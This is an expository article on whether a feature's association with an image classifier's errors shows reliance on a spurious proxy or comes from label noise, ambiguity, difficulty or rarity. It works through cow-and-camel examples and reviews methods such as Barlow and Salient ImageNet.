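# Difficulty, ambiguity and label noise as confounds when a feature's activity predicts a model's errors

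## What it means for a feature to track a model's errors

A neural network that classifies photographs turns each picture into numbers, layer by layer, until the last numbers give its answer. Many of the numbers in between respond to recognisable things such as fur, grass or the curve of a horn. Interpretability researchers study these numbers, and some use them to explain the network's mistakes. One of these numbers may be higher on the inputs the network gets wrong because the network relies on a cue that is only correlated with the right answer. It may also be higher because those inputs are rare, ambiguous, hard or mislabeled, in which case it may have nothing to do with why the network fails.

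### Features and their activity

The simplest inner quantity is a neuron, a unit that produces one number. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe an ideal neuron whose value is large whenever the word "blue" appears and near zero otherwise. Changing this value shifts the network's output towards or away from blue things. Real neurons often respond strongly to several unrelated concepts, so researchers also study directions, which are weighted combinations of many neurons, and the units of a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a tool that rewrites a network's internal state as many features, few of them active at once. Neurons, directions and SAE units are all called "features". *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) traces this loose vocabulary to real disagreement about the right level of analysis.

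For studying errors, it is enough to define a feature broadly, as any measurable quantity inside a network that responds to some property of the input. A feature's activity is how strongly it responds to a given input. Barez and colleagues use a stricter definition, in which a feature's activity must both predict a concept and be causally relevant to it. A correlation with errors cannot establish causal relevance.

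### The cow, the camel and the pasture

Suppose a network must tell cows from camels. In an example from *Improving Group Robustness Under Noisy Labels Using Predictive Uncertainty* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2022), 98% of the cows and 5% of the camels stand on green pasture, and the rest stand in the desert. A feature that responds to the animal's shape is an intended feature, since the task is about shape. A feature that responds to pasture is a proxy feature, because pasture only correlates with cows in the training data. A proxy feature is also called a spurious feature, a spurious cue or a shortcut. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) defines a spurious feature as one that, during training, carries information about the answer that the core (intended) feature lacks, and in deployment carries none. With cows and camels, this happens in training when the animal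 is blurred or half hidden and the background indicates which animal it is.

A crude network that uses only the background to classify photographs of 1,000 cows and 1,000 camels gets 980 cows and 950 camels right, an accuracy of 96.5% with no information about the animals. Its 70 errors are 20 cows in the desert and 50 camels on pasture. Ordinary testing will not expose the problem if the test photographs come from the same source and have the same proportions. Delzer and Bender (2026) make this point about benchmarks in general in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, and warn that accuracy can drop sharply when the network is used in surroundings where the cue has changed. The "Clever Hans" of their title was a horse that appeared to do arithmetic by using signals unrelated to the sums.

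The example resembles errors found in real networks. *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* (2024) describes earlier findings of networks that label an empty green pasture "ox" and a cow in the desert "camel". Whether pasture is a proxy depends on what the network is meant to classify. For a network built to sort landscapes, pasture would be the intended feature. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024) notes that researchers often call a correlation spurious when the features a model uses differ from those its developers consider relevant.

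### From errors back to a proxy

The inference from error-tracking (a statistical association between a feature's activity and the model's errors) to proxy reliance has five steps.

1. In the training data the proxy and the intended property usually agree, so a network can score well by using either.
2. On some inputs they part, as when a camel stands on pasture.
3. A network whose output depends on the proxy errs on those inputs.
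4. On such an error the proxy feature is active although the intended property is missing.
5. So a feature that is regularly active on the errors is probably a proxy that the network relies on.

Unlike steps 1 to 4, which go from cause to effect, step 5 is an inference from effect to cause. It is only as strong as the case against every other cause of the same effect.

Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, measure reliance directly when the candidate proxy is already known. They give each pair of inputs a score of 1 if the network gives both the same answer and 0 if it doesn't, then subtract 1 if the true classes are the same. When a pair shows the same animal on different backgrounds, the background-only network gives two different answers and scores −1. When a pair shows different animals on the same background, it gives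 the same answer twice and scores +1. The shortcut bias is half the difference between the average scores for the two kinds of pair, here (1 − (−1))/2 = 1, the highest possible value. A network that went by the animal alone would score 0 on both kinds of pair, so its bias would be 0.

Error-tracking is for the more common situation in which nobody knows the proxy beforehand. A theorem of Li and colleagues states that any classifier with an accuracy strictly between 0 and 1 has some shortcut, provided a perfectly reliable core feature exists. This gives little help in finding the proxy, because their definition of a shortcut is broad enough that the network's own output, treated as a property of the input, will usually satisfy it. Saying that some shortcut exists is then little more than saying that the network makes errors. Researchers still have to find a particular feature and show that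 the output depends on it.

### False positives and false negatives

For the class "cow", a false positive is a camel that the network labels a cow, and a false negative is a cow that it labels a camel. (With only two classes, each false positive for "cow" is also a false negative for "camel".) The pasture feature is active on all 50 false positives but inactive on all 20 false negatives, because the network mislabels those cows when their images show no pasture. Anyone who looks only for features that are active on errors will overlook the false negatives.

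*Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022) deals with false positives, such as the answer "hummingbird" for a photograph of a bird feeder with no hummingbird in it. In *Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction* (2020), Singla, Nushi and colleagues group images by the model's answer to study false positives and by the dataset's label to study false negatives.

An inactive feature is harder to interpret than an active one. Singla and colleagues distinguish spurious features from overemphasized ones, which belong to the class but carry too much weight in the network's decision. A network that recognised cows mainly by their horns would miss hornless cows. Its horn feature would be inactive on those errors, just as the pasture feature is inactive on the desert cows, even though horns, unlike pasture, are part of the animal.

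### Recorded errors and true errors

In practice, researchers identify a model's errors by comparing its answers with the dataset's labels, which may themselves be wrong. A recorded error is a disagreement with the label, while a true error is a disagreement with the correct answer. If an annotator mislabels a cow as "camel", a network that answers "cow" makes a recorded error but not a true one, and a network that answers "camel" makes a true error that is recorded as a correct answer.

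Labeling mistakes are common even in heavily used data. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) re-annotated the validation images of ImageNet, a standard benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes, and found about 12% of the original labels incorrect. In the preprint *Hard or Mislabeled?*, Guo (2026) uses their annotations to examine which images have wrong labels. Excluding images on which the annotators were unsure, Guo finds that 11.1% of labels are wrong overall. The share is 28% among images that one ResNet-50 (a widely used image network) misclassifies, and 61% among those that all 66 classifiers in one group misclassify. A model's recorded errors therefore include a much higher share of wrong labels than the dataset as a whole.

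### Two measures of error-tracking

Studies of error-tracking commonly report one of two numbers. Suppose the pasture feature has activities of 9, 7 and 4 on three camels that a network misclassifies as cows, and of 8, 3, 2 and 1 on four that it classifies correctly.

AUROC is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the rate of correct alarms against the rate of false alarms as the alarm threshold changes. *Thrifty wide-context models of B cell receptor somatic hypermutation*, a biology paper, describes it more simply as the probability of ranking a random pair correctly, with one member drawn from each group. Here there are 3 × 4 = 12 pairs of one error and one correct answer, and a tie would count as half. Among the errors, the activity of 9 exceeds those of all four correct answers, and the activities of 7 and 4 exceed three each. The error therefore has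 the higher activity in 10 of the 12 pairs, and the AUROC is 0.83. A value of 0.5 is chance, and a value below 0.5 means that the feature tends to be less active on errors.

*Not normal*, a simulation study of effect sizes, defines Cohen's d as the difference between the two group means divided by the pooled standard deviation, which combines the spread of both groups. The means are 6.67 and 3.5 and the pooled standard deviation is 2.89, so d is about 1.1, meaning that average activity is slightly more than one standard deviation higher on the errors. By convention 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large, though *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science* warns that these benchmarks are arbitrary. If activity follows a bell curve of equal width in both groups, a d of 0.8 corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.71. Features that are inactive on most inputs break that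 assumption, and d and AUROC can then suggest quite different degrees of separation between the groups.

Both numbers depend heavily on which inputs are compared. The results below are for the background-only network and its 2,000 photographs, with the pasture feature either on or off.

| Images compared | Errors with pasture | Correct answers with pasture | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 2,000 | 50 of 70 | 980 of 1,930 | 0.60 |
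| Camels only | 50 of 50 | 0 of 950 | 1.00 |
| Cows only | 0 of 20 | 980 of 980 | 0.00 |
| Images answered "cow" | 50 of 50 | 980 of 980 | 0.50 |

This network relies entirely on pasture, yet the pooled AUROC is only 0.60. The feature is active on every image that the network classifies as a cow, so it does not track errors at all among those images. A weak association is therefore poor evidence that a network does not rely on proxies.

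### Other reasons for a feature to be active on errors

Even a strong association between a feature's activity and a model's errors is hard to interpret, because proxy reliance is only one source of error. Some evidence suggests it accounts for a minority of errors. *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* attributes at most 15% of the errors that leading models of the time made on man-made objects to spurious correlations.

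Suppose the training set holds only a handful of photographs taken from directly overhead. The network does badly on overhead views because they are rare, so a feature that responds to the camera angle will be active on its errors, although nothing in the training data tied that angle to camels. Other images are ambiguous, meaning that careful annotators will disagree about the label. For example, a humped animal far off in the haze may be a young camel or a zebu, a kind of cattle. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) describes a real case in which an unusual type of cow has one confident label, although not every annotator would identify it as a cow. A hump feature would track the recorded errors on such animals, and some of those errors would depend on which annotator's opinion became the label.

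A photo of a cow behind a thick hedge, with an ear and a flank showing, is merely difficult, because people who take their time agree on the answer. Many networks still get it wrong, and a feature that responds to hedges will be active on those errors. Label noise can be more misleading, because the recorded errors may not be the network's errors at all. If an annotator labeled every cow from one farm "camel", a feature that responds to the farm's red barn will be active on recorded errors even when the network is right about every cow.

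These explanations also overlap with the competing one. An image of a cow in the desert exposes a model's reliance on the background, but it is also rare, at 20 in 1,000. Oh and colleagues point out that a high loss (the penalty training assigns to a bad answer) can mean either that an image belongs to such a minority or that its label is wrong.

A feature that clearly responds to the background may still play no part in the model's answer. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, distinguish information that a network represents from information that its later computations use, and showing that information is represented does not establish that it is used. In a small preprint by Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, one feature separated a language model's failures from its successes better than any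 other (d = 2.93), but setting it to zero did not restore the right answers, so it was not what was causing the failures.

### What depends on the answer

If the network relies on pasture, the network or its training data has to change. The obvious remedy is to collect more images of cows in deserts and camels on grass. Delzer and Bender compare several others, including retraining the last layer on a small balanced set of images and removing the direction that represents the background from the network's internal state. If the labels are wrong, they need correcting instead. Volkov and colleagues' new labels raised measured accuracy by up to 1.2% for conventionally trained image models and by 5 to 6% for multimodal language models, with no change to any model.

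A wrong diagnosis can make the model worse. If mislabeled images are mistaken for evidence of a proxy, extra training on them teaches the network the annotators' mistakes. Oh and colleagues observed that a label error rate of only 10% could impair methods that focus on high-loss examples. If the desert cows are instead mistaken for labeling errors, deleting them would remove the only training images that show cows without grass.

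## Image-classifier studies that trace errors to features

Before 2020, researchers who wanted to know when an image classifier fails usually had to list the attributes that might matter, such as rain or low light, and pay people to label the images for them. They could not discover an attribute that nobody had thought to list. Barlow, a method by Singla and colleagues, instead searches about two thousand neurons for those whose activity predicts a model's failures. People then only have to recognise what those neurons respond to.

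### How Barlow works

Barlow's features are the 2,048 neurons in the layer just before the output of an adversarially trained ResNet-50. In adversarial training, an algorithm alters each image slightly, in whatever way most increases the loss, and the network learns to give the right answer anyway. Neurons in such a network tend to respond to things people can recognise, which is much less common after ordinary training. The model being inspected can be a different one, and in the main experiments it is an ordinary ResNet-50.

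The analysis goes class by class.

1. Collect all images with a given label (for false negatives) or a given answer from the model (for false positives).
2. Mark the recorded errors as failures.
3. Keep the 20 features with the most mutual information with failure, meaning those whose activity most reduces the uncertainty about whether the model fails.
4. Fit a decision tree with at most three levels that predicts failure from these features. Each level asks whether a feature's activity is below some threshold, and the images end up in groups called leaves.
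5. Show people the feature behind an important split, using the images that activate it most, heatmaps of where it responds, and copies of images altered to increase its activity.

Two fractions describe each leaf, its error rate (ER) and its error coverage (EC):

ER = failures in the leaf ÷ images in the leaf

EC = failures in the leaf ÷ failures in the whole group

A useful rule needs both a high error rate (ER) and high error coverage (EC), the share of all failures that fall in the leaf. A leaf with two images, both misclassified, has an error rate of 100% but accounts for almost none of the failures. The average leaf error rate (ALER) is the sum of ER × EC over all leaves of the tree, which equals the expected error rate of the leaf containing a randomly chosen failure. ALER equals the group's base error rate if all leaves have the same error rate, and otherwise exceeds it. Even a split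 on random noise will usually raise ALER slightly on the images used to fit the tree, so a small gain there is weak evidence that the split is informative.

### The purse and its buckle

The ordinary ResNet-50 misclassifies 30.85% of the images labeled "purse". The best single split uses a feature that, judging by its heatmaps, responds to buckles. When its activity is below 0.3641, the error rate rises to 41.79%, and this leaf holds 64.09% of the failures. ImageNet has about 1,300 training images per class, which would give roughly these counts:

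| Purse images | Images | Failures | Error rate | Error coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buckle feature weak | 615 | 257 | 41.8% | 64.1% |
| Buckle feature strong | 685 | 144 | 21.0% | 35.9% |
| All | 1,300 | 401 | 30.9% | 100% |

The ALER is 0.418 × 0.641 + 0.210 × 0.359 = 0.343, about 3.5 percentage points above the base error rate. If the feature is classed only as weak or strong, its AUROC is about 0.38. The association is real but modest, since the network still correctly classifies 358 of the 615 purses with a weak buckle feature.

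Singla and colleagues present the buckle as an overemphasized feature rather than a spurious one. They may be right, but a purse that is half hidden, seen from behind or tiny in the frame will also show no buckle, and it would be hard to recognize even for a network that did not use buckles.

This doubt extends to most of the published examples. The paper lists 44 rules with a single split, and in 43 of them errors rise when a feature is weak. The exception is the maillot, a swimsuit, where the error rate rises from 65.9% to 75.6% when a feature for water is strong. Some of these features respond to close-up views. For images labeled "tiger cat", the error rate rises from 49.7% to 87.5% when a feature for close-up faces is weak. A cat far from the camera is harder to identify whatever the network relies on.

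Even a feature that is probably only a proxy for the class can be less active on errors. When the network answers "Rhodesian ridgeback", a breed of dog, it is wrong 20.9% of the time, but 31.8% of the time when a feature for dog collars is weak. A collar isn't part of the breed, but if ridgebacks in ImageNet often wear one, answers supported by a collar will be right more often, as long as the images come from the same source.

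Barlow was also less successful with false positives, where an active proxy should show up. Singla and colleagues counted the classes in which a single split produced a leaf that had an error rate more than 10 percentage points above the base rate and contained more than 20% of the failures. For the ordinary ResNet-50, 59.6% of classes met this criterion when images were grouped by label, but only 21.1% did when they were grouped by the model's prediction. With trees three levels deep, the figures were 90.0% and 64.9%. The low numbers do not show that the network avoids proxies, because a proxy may behave like the pasture feature among images the model classifies as "cow".

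### Labels, borrowed features and human judgement

Barlow identifies failures using the original ImageNet training labels. Singla and colleagues chose the training images because the validation set has only 50 per class, so the failures they study are on images whose labels the network was trained on. An error rate of 66% on maillots from the training set is a reason to suspect the labels, or the distinction between that class and similar ones. A suitcase mislabeled as a purse may activate the buckle feature weakly simply because there is no purse in the picture. The corrected labels from Volkov and colleagues are for the validation images, so they can't be used to separate true errors from labeling mistakes among Barlow's failures.

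The features used to inspect the ordinary network also came from another network. Singla and colleagues advise treating such features as attributes of the data, which the inspected model may not represent. Their purse result therefore shows that the ordinary network fails more often on purses without visible buckles, but not that it has a buckle detector. When they instead inspected the adversarially trained network with its own features, the share of classes with a useful single split rose from 59.6% to 97.7% for groups by label, and from 21.1% to 78.7% for groups by answer. That network makes more errors, but its trees also scored better in comparisons at similar base error rates.

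Finally, people have to decide whether a feature is spurious or relevant but overweighted. In a study, 14 machine-learning practitioners at Microsoft each looked at two groups of images. All of them could describe the features of at least one group, but four could not describe those of the other, in some cases because a feature mixed two concepts such as sky and wires. One participant recognised that a feature detected hair and objected to its use for classifying seat belts. People can judge whether hair is part of what defines a seat belt, but finding out whether the network uses the feature requires a causal test. Singla and colleagues describe their analysis as correlational and leave causal tests to future work.

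### Salient ImageNet and the noise test

A year after Barlow, Singla stopped selecting features by their association with failure. In *Salient ImageNet*, Singla and Feizi (2021) point out that a network may classify every image correctly by using a proxy, which then has almost no mutual information with failure. For each class, they instead selected the five features that contribute most to the adversarially trained network's answer. A feature's contribution is its average activity on images given that answer, multiplied by its weight in the last layer. Five crowd workers then judged whether each feature was part of the object ("core") or a separate object or background ("spurious").

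Their example of the drake, a male duck, supports the objection. An ordinary ResNet-50 classified 95.4% of the drake images correctly. Adding random noise to any of the spurious regions, such as the water, lowered accuracy by at least 41.5 points, while adding it to any core region, such as the bird's head, lowered accuracy by at most 4.6. The model therefore made few errors on the original images that could have exposed its reliance on water. Of the 93 classes with a spurious feature, 34 had one that, when corrupted, lowered accuracy by at least 20 points more than corrupting at least one of the core features did.

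Singla, Moayeri and Feizi (2022), in *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet*, extended the dataset from 232 classes to all 1,000. Workers judged 630 of the 5,000 pairs of class and feature to be spurious, and 357 classes had at least one. For each image the dataset includes masks, which are maps of where a feature responds. To test a model, the researchers change each pixel value x to

x + σ · z · (1 − c)

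where c is close to 1 on the core region and 0 elsewhere, z is random noise drawn from a bell curve, and σ, set to 0.25, controls its strength. The accuracy that remains is the core accuracy. Noise on the core region instead gives the spurious accuracy.

Some models tolerate noise anywhere in an image, so Singla, Moayeri and Feizi divide the gap between the two accuracies by the largest gap possible for a model with the same average. They call the result relative core sensitivity. A ResNet-50 with a core accuracy of 84.5% and a spurious accuracy of 57.6% has an average of 71.0%, so its largest possible gap is 2 × (100 − 71.0) = 58 points and its relative core sensitivity is 26.9/58 = 0.46. Across 42 models, transformers averaged 0.23 and convolutional networks such as ResNets averaged 0.41. An adversarially trained ResNet-50, the kind that supplies Barlow's features, scored 0.31, so it relies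 relatively more on surroundings than the ordinary network it stands in for.

The noise test compares each image with a corrupted copy of itself. A rare or hard image is still rare or hard after corruption, which removes much of the confounding that affects Barlow. The test's main weakness is that its masks can be inaccurate. Workers confirmed that a feature's masks marked the same thing across images for 96.5% of core pairs but only 86.8% of spurious ones, and the masks can extend onto the object. Singla, Moayeri and Feizi reduced this problem by enlarging the core mask and treating everything outside it as spurious. The test still misses cues without a location, such as a person's gender.

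The same work used the masks in a training method called core risk minimization. The network learns from images with noise outside the core region, so that it must rely on the object. Together with a penalty on sensitivity to the surroundings, this training raised core accuracy from 52.0% to 63.9%, while accuracy on clean images was essentially unchanged (74.4% and 75.0%).

### When spurious features are more active on errors

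Singla, Moayeri and Feizi also ran an error analysis without noise, using the adversarially trained network's own features and errors. For each of 324 classes, they took the images the network assigned to that class and compared the average activity of the class's core and spurious features on wrong and right answers.

In 84 classes, the wrong answers had higher spurious activity and lower core activity. In one example, the network called a fireboat an airship, apparently because of a feature for cloudy sky. In 17 classes, core features were more active on the wrong answers and spurious features were more active on the right ones. The researchers conclude that spurious features can help as well as hurt, and give the example of a matchstick mostly outside the picture, which the network identified by its flame. In the remaining 223 classes, core and spurious activity did not move in opposite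 directions.

The count uses only the sign of each difference, not its size, and the images are again training images with their original labels. Label noise is still a poor explanation for the 84 classes. If an image showed an airship but had the wrong label, the core airship features should be about as active as on correct answers, but in these classes core features were less active on errors. Wrong labels, or photographs with several objects, would instead produce high core activity on supposed errors, so some of the 17 classes may have a labeling problem rather than helpful spurious features. Each class's images were those that most strongly activated its own features. This selection raises spurious activity on correct answers, which makes the 84 harder to obtain by chance. It also raises core activity on correct answers, which makes the lower core activity on errors weaker evidence.

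### Sparse decision layers

A classifier's last layer adds up weighted features to give each class a score. Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, refitted this layer with a penalty on the weights, so that each ImageNet class used only 20 to 30 features instead of 2,048. Accuracy fell from 74.0% to 72.2%. They found that the more features two classes shared, the more often the network confused them. Piers and suspension bridges, for example, shared several features, and the network mistook them for each other at rates of 16% and 24%. But piers and suspension bridges look alike, and people might confuse some of them too. Classes that share more features would be confused more often whether those features were proxies or real similarities.

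For each error, Wong and colleagues also set to zero the feature that most favoured the wrong answer over the labeled one. This alone changed the answer to the dataset's label in over 30% of errors, and in 26% for an adversarially trained network. These errors therefore depended on those features, but that does not make the features proxies, since every wrong answer has some feature that favours it most.

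Crowd workers who did not know the classes said the responsible feature matched the image in 70.7% of cases, compared with 16.6% for a random feature. In 60.1% of cases, they preferred it to the top feature of the labeled class. They might make the same judgments if the network's answer was right and the label was wrong. Setting the feature to zero would then turn a correct answer into an error.

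### Later methods

*Spurious Features Everywhere* uses a stricter test for false positives, showing a network images that contain the suspected proxy but not the object, such as a bird feeder without a hummingbird. If the hummingbird is absent, the answer "hummingbird" is an error whatever the original label was. The paper's correction, SpuFix, reduces a classifier's dependence on already identified proxies without new labels or retraining.

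Much of the later work is called error slice discovery, where a slice is a group of inputs that share an attribute and have a high error rate. *FailureAtlas* (2025) describes how earlier methods clustered failures by their internal representations, while later ones tagged images with attributes and then grouped them by tag. The clusters were often incoherent, and the tagging methods still have difficulty isolating what causes the failures. *GH-ESD* (2025) adds that the benchmarks mostly contain simplified spurious correlations. *CB-SLICE* (2026), for example, measures whether each slice it finds consists mainly of images from one known failure mode. Success on this measure shows that a method can recover a known type of failure, which is easier than deciding whether an unfamiliar group of errors comes from a proxy or from bad labels.

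*A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation* (2026), which deals with medical images, looks for attributes associated with a much higher error rate within a class. This is the same basic comparison as Barlow's split of purses by their buckles, and both treat the dataset's labels as correct.

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) have since made it easier to study a model through its own features. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) presents SAEfarer, a tool that displays how features relate to a text classifier's answers. One feature correlates with science and technology articles that the model misclassifies as business. Some of those articles may well belong in both categories, which the correlation alone can't rule out. In *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, a single-author preprint,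 Sharma (2026) trained an SAE on an aircraft classifier's internal activity, then suppressed selected features and measured the change in the classifier's scores and confidence. This tests whether the model uses a feature, which Barlow could not do. But some of the SAE features responded to several unrelated things, and Sharma selected features for their connection to aircraft classes rather than to errors.

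## How mislabeled, ambiguous and difficult examples produce the same correlation

A buckle feature may be less active on misclassified purses only because purses without a visible buckle are harder to recognise. Wrong labels, ambiguity and rarity can have similar effects. In the examples below, a feature's activity correlates with the network's recorded errors even though the network does not use that feature. The percentages are hypothetical.

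*Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) surveys published cases of slices, or subsets of the data, on which models did badly, and identifies three common types. In a rare slice, the model had seen few training examples. In a correlation slice, it relied on a proxy. In a noisy-label slice, more labels were wrong than elsewhere. The paper tests its method on 1,235 cases of these types, built from photographs, chest X-rays and brain recordings. The method found the right slice in 36% of them, and finding it counted as a success whatever had caused the errors.

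### Wrong labels

Suppose a feature responds to the red barn on one farm. Let e be the network's true error rate and n the share of wrong labels, and assume for now that the two kinds of mistake are independent. With two classes, a recorded error arises in one of two ways:

- the network is wrong and the label is right, with probability e(1 − n);
- the network is right and the label is wrong, with probability (1 − e)n.

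When both are wrong they agree, and the true error goes unrecorded. Adding the two probabilities gives

recorded error rate = e(1 − n) + (1 − e)n = e + n(1 − 2e)

Manwani and Sastry (2011), in *Noise Tolerance under Risk Minimization*, derive the same formula in the form n + (1 − 2n)e.

Now suppose the network is wrong on 5% of images, whether or not they contain a barn. If 2% of the labels on images without a barn are wrong, the recorded error rate there is 0.05 + 0.02 × 0.9 = 6.8%. If 20% of the labels on images with a barn are wrong, the rate is 0.05 + 0.20 × 0.9 = 23%, and 19 of those 23 percentage points are correct answers counted as errors because the label is wrong. With equal numbers of images in the two groups, the barn feature predicts recorded errors with an AUROC of 0.66, higher than the pasture feature's 0.60 for the background-only network.

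The result does not depend much on whether the network's true errors are independent of the label errors. If all the network's true errors on barn images fell on wrongly labeled ones, the recorded error rate would be 15%, and if none did, it would be 25%. For the other images, the range is 3% to 7%. The recorded gap is therefore at least 8 points, although the true gap is zero.

Label noise at a uniform rate n multiplies any true gap in error rates by 1 − 2n, so 10% noise turns a gap of 20 points into one of 16. Uniform noise cannot create a gap on average, so label noise can explain a pooled association only if it is concentrated on images where the feature is active. *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability* (2025) gives a medical example of how this could happen, in which a less experienced radiologist works at a hospital that mainly serves one population.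 A feature that responds to some visible trait of those patients, or to the hospital's scanner, would then correlate with recorded errors.

Label noise can also distort measurements on small groups, even when its rate is the same everywhere. In *Quantifying and mitigating the impact of label errors on model disparity metrics*, Adebayo, Hall and colleagues (2023) kept a trained model fixed and flipped up to 30% of the test labels at random. On an income-prediction task, flipping 10% of labels changed the calibration error, which measures how far a model's confidence departs from its accuracy, by at least 20%. In every dataset, the percentage change was greater for the smallest group than for the largest. The researchers attribute this to the large effect of a few flips in a small group. The same problem arises for a feature that is active on only a few dozen inputs.

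Wrong labels can also hide a true gap between groups, especially if the network has learned from them. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) calls this the "biased ruler effect". In one of its experiments, on photographs of faces, label corruption in one group was raised from 50% to 75%. The gap between groups fell from 11.4% to 10.0% when measured against the corrupted labels, but rose from 5.5% to 17.0% when measured against clean ones.

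### Ambiguous images

Suppose 60% of careful annotators would call a distant humped animal a cow and 40% would call it a camel, and the dataset records one randomly chosen annotator's answer. *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?* (Ishida, Yamane and colleagues, 2022) treats ordinary labels as random draws of this kind. A network's best strategy is to always answer "cow", but it will still disagree with the label 40% of the time.

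For two classes, the lowest achievable error rate, or Bayes error, is the average over all inputs of

min(η, 1 − η)

where η is the probability that the label is "cow". An image on which everyone agrees contributes nothing, and an even split contributes 50%. Ishida and colleagues note that the Bayes error tends to be low for natural images and higher for medical ones, where even specialists can disagree.

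A feature that responds to haze will predict errors if haze makes animals ambiguous. If annotators split 60/40 on half of the hazy images and agree on all other images, the best possible network will have a recorded error rate of 20% in haze and 0% elsewhere, even when it never uses the haze.

Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018) prove a general version of this result in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* They split a group's error rate into noise, bias and variance. Noise is the part that no model could avoid, bias comes from systematic departures from the best possible answer, and variance comes from which training examples the model happened to receive. If noise differs between two groups, a model can have equal error rates on both only if it gets more information or gives worse-than-optimal answers. They studied demographic groups, but the proof also applies to inputs grouped by whether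 a feature is active.

Mathematically, ambiguity is label noise with e = 0 and n = 40%, and Manwani and Sastry include overlapping classes in their account of noise. In practice, though, an ambiguous image has no agreed label to restore. If a network answers "cow" for an ambiguous image labeled "camel", a second annotator will confirm the recorded error 40% of the time. A careful second annotator would almost never confirm the error if the image were plainly a mislabeled cow.

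### Difficulty and the mix of inputs

Some images, such as a cow behind a hedge, are merely hard. Let the network be wrong on 5% of easy images and 40% of hard ones, regardless of whether a hedge feature is active. If the feature is active mostly on hard images, its error rates might look like this:

| Hedge feature | Easy images | Hard images | Error rate on easy | Error rate on hard | Overall error rate |
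|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active | 20% | 80% | 5% | 40% | 33% |
| Inactive | 80% | 20% | 5% | 40% | 12% |

The overall gap is 21 points, but there is no gap within either stratum (a set of inputs of similar difficulty). The feature only helps predict which stratum an image belongs to.

Any gap in error rates can be split into these two parts. For each stratum, let p be its share of a group's images and e the error rate on it. Then, summing over strata,

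gap = Σ (p_active − p_inactive) × e_inactive + Σ p_active × (e_active − e_inactive)

The first sum is the composition part, which here is 0.6 × 40 − 0.6 × 5 = 21 points. The second is the within-stratum part, which here is 0 points. Labor economists use the same method, the Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition, to study wage differences. They call the two parts the composition effect and the structure effect (*Decomposition analysis to identify intervention targets for reducing disparities*, 2017).

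When both parts are present, the split depends on which group's error rates are used to weight the change in composition. Suppose the error rate on hard images rises to 60% when the feature is active, perhaps because the network does rely on it. The overall error rate is now 49% when the feature is active and 12% when it is inactive, a gap of 37 points. The formula above assigns 21 points to composition and 16 to the within-stratum difference. An equally valid version uses the active group's error rates as weights and assigns 33 points to composition and 4 to the within-stratum difference.

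Quintero, Shreekumar and colleagues (2026) show in *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?* that the choice of reference group can reverse a conclusion. They studied hospital deaths among intensive-care patients with moderately raised heart rates, where mortality was 3.5 points higher for men than for women. With women as the reference group, differences in the patients' condition at admission accounted for 2.1 points of the gap. With men as the reference group, they accounted for −0.7 points, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Quintero and colleagues recommend reporting both results. When a feature only marks difficulty, the two results agree, because the error rate within each stratum is the same whether or not the feature is active.

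Coarse difficulty strata can leave a gap in error rates that looks like proxy reliance. A "hard" stratum might include images with error rates of 30% and of 50%. If the harder kind makes up 70% of the hard images with an active hedge feature but only 30% of those with an inactive one, the error rates will be 44% and 36%. That 8-point gap still comes from the mix of images within the stratum. Controlling for a difficulty measure that already reflects the proxy's effect leads to overcontrol, which removes part of that effect.

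Opposite gaps in different subgroups can also cancel out in an average. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) similarly splits a change in performance into two parts, then searches for subgroups in which either part is large. For the pasture feature, the relevant subgroups are the two animals.

### Rare images

Rarity produces a gap through the same arithmetic, with common and rare images in place of easy and hard ones. Chen and colleagues model the error rate on a group as a curve that falls as the number of training examples m grows, towards a floor that more data cannot lower. One such curve is

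error rate = 2% + 1/√m

The error rate is 4% on side views, which have 2,500 training photographs, and 22% on overhead views, which have 25. If overhead views make up 80% of the images on which a feature is active and 20% of the images on which it is inactive, the overall error rates are 18.4% and 7.6%. The whole 10.8-point gap comes from the different proportions of overhead views in the two groups.

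A within-stratum comparison is impossible, however, if the feature is active on every overhead view and on nothing else. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023) faced a similar limit in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*. Their model for predicting employment was 70% accurate in West Virginia, where its training data came from, but 61% accurate in Maryland. They compared the two states only over the kinds of people common in both, and used a separate term in their decomposition of the accuracy drop for people who were rare or absent in the training data.

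Another way to check is to add overhead photographs to the training data. This should shrink a gap caused by rarity but do little about one caused by ambiguity, which is part of the error that remains however much data is added. The new photographs need the same mix of animals and backgrounds as the old ones, because extra camels on pasture would also weaken any reliance on background as a proxy for the animal.

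### What each explanation predicts

The predictions below assume that only one explanation applies at a time. "Strata" are groups of examples of similar difficulty, and the feature is one that tends to appear with a particular class, as pasture does with cows.

| Explanation | Do errors lean toward the feature's class? | Do errors survive relabeling? | Do people also err? | Does the gap persist within strata? | Does changing the feature change the answer? |
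|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy reliance | Yes | Yes | Rarely | Yes | Yes |
| Label noise | Sometimes | No | Rarely, though they disagree with the label | Yes | No |
| Ambiguity | Only if annotators favour that class | Some do | They disagree with one another | Often | No |
| Difficulty | Usually not | Yes | Often, if hurried | No | No |
| Rarity | Usually not | Yes | Rarely | Yes, unless the strata also reflect rarity | No |

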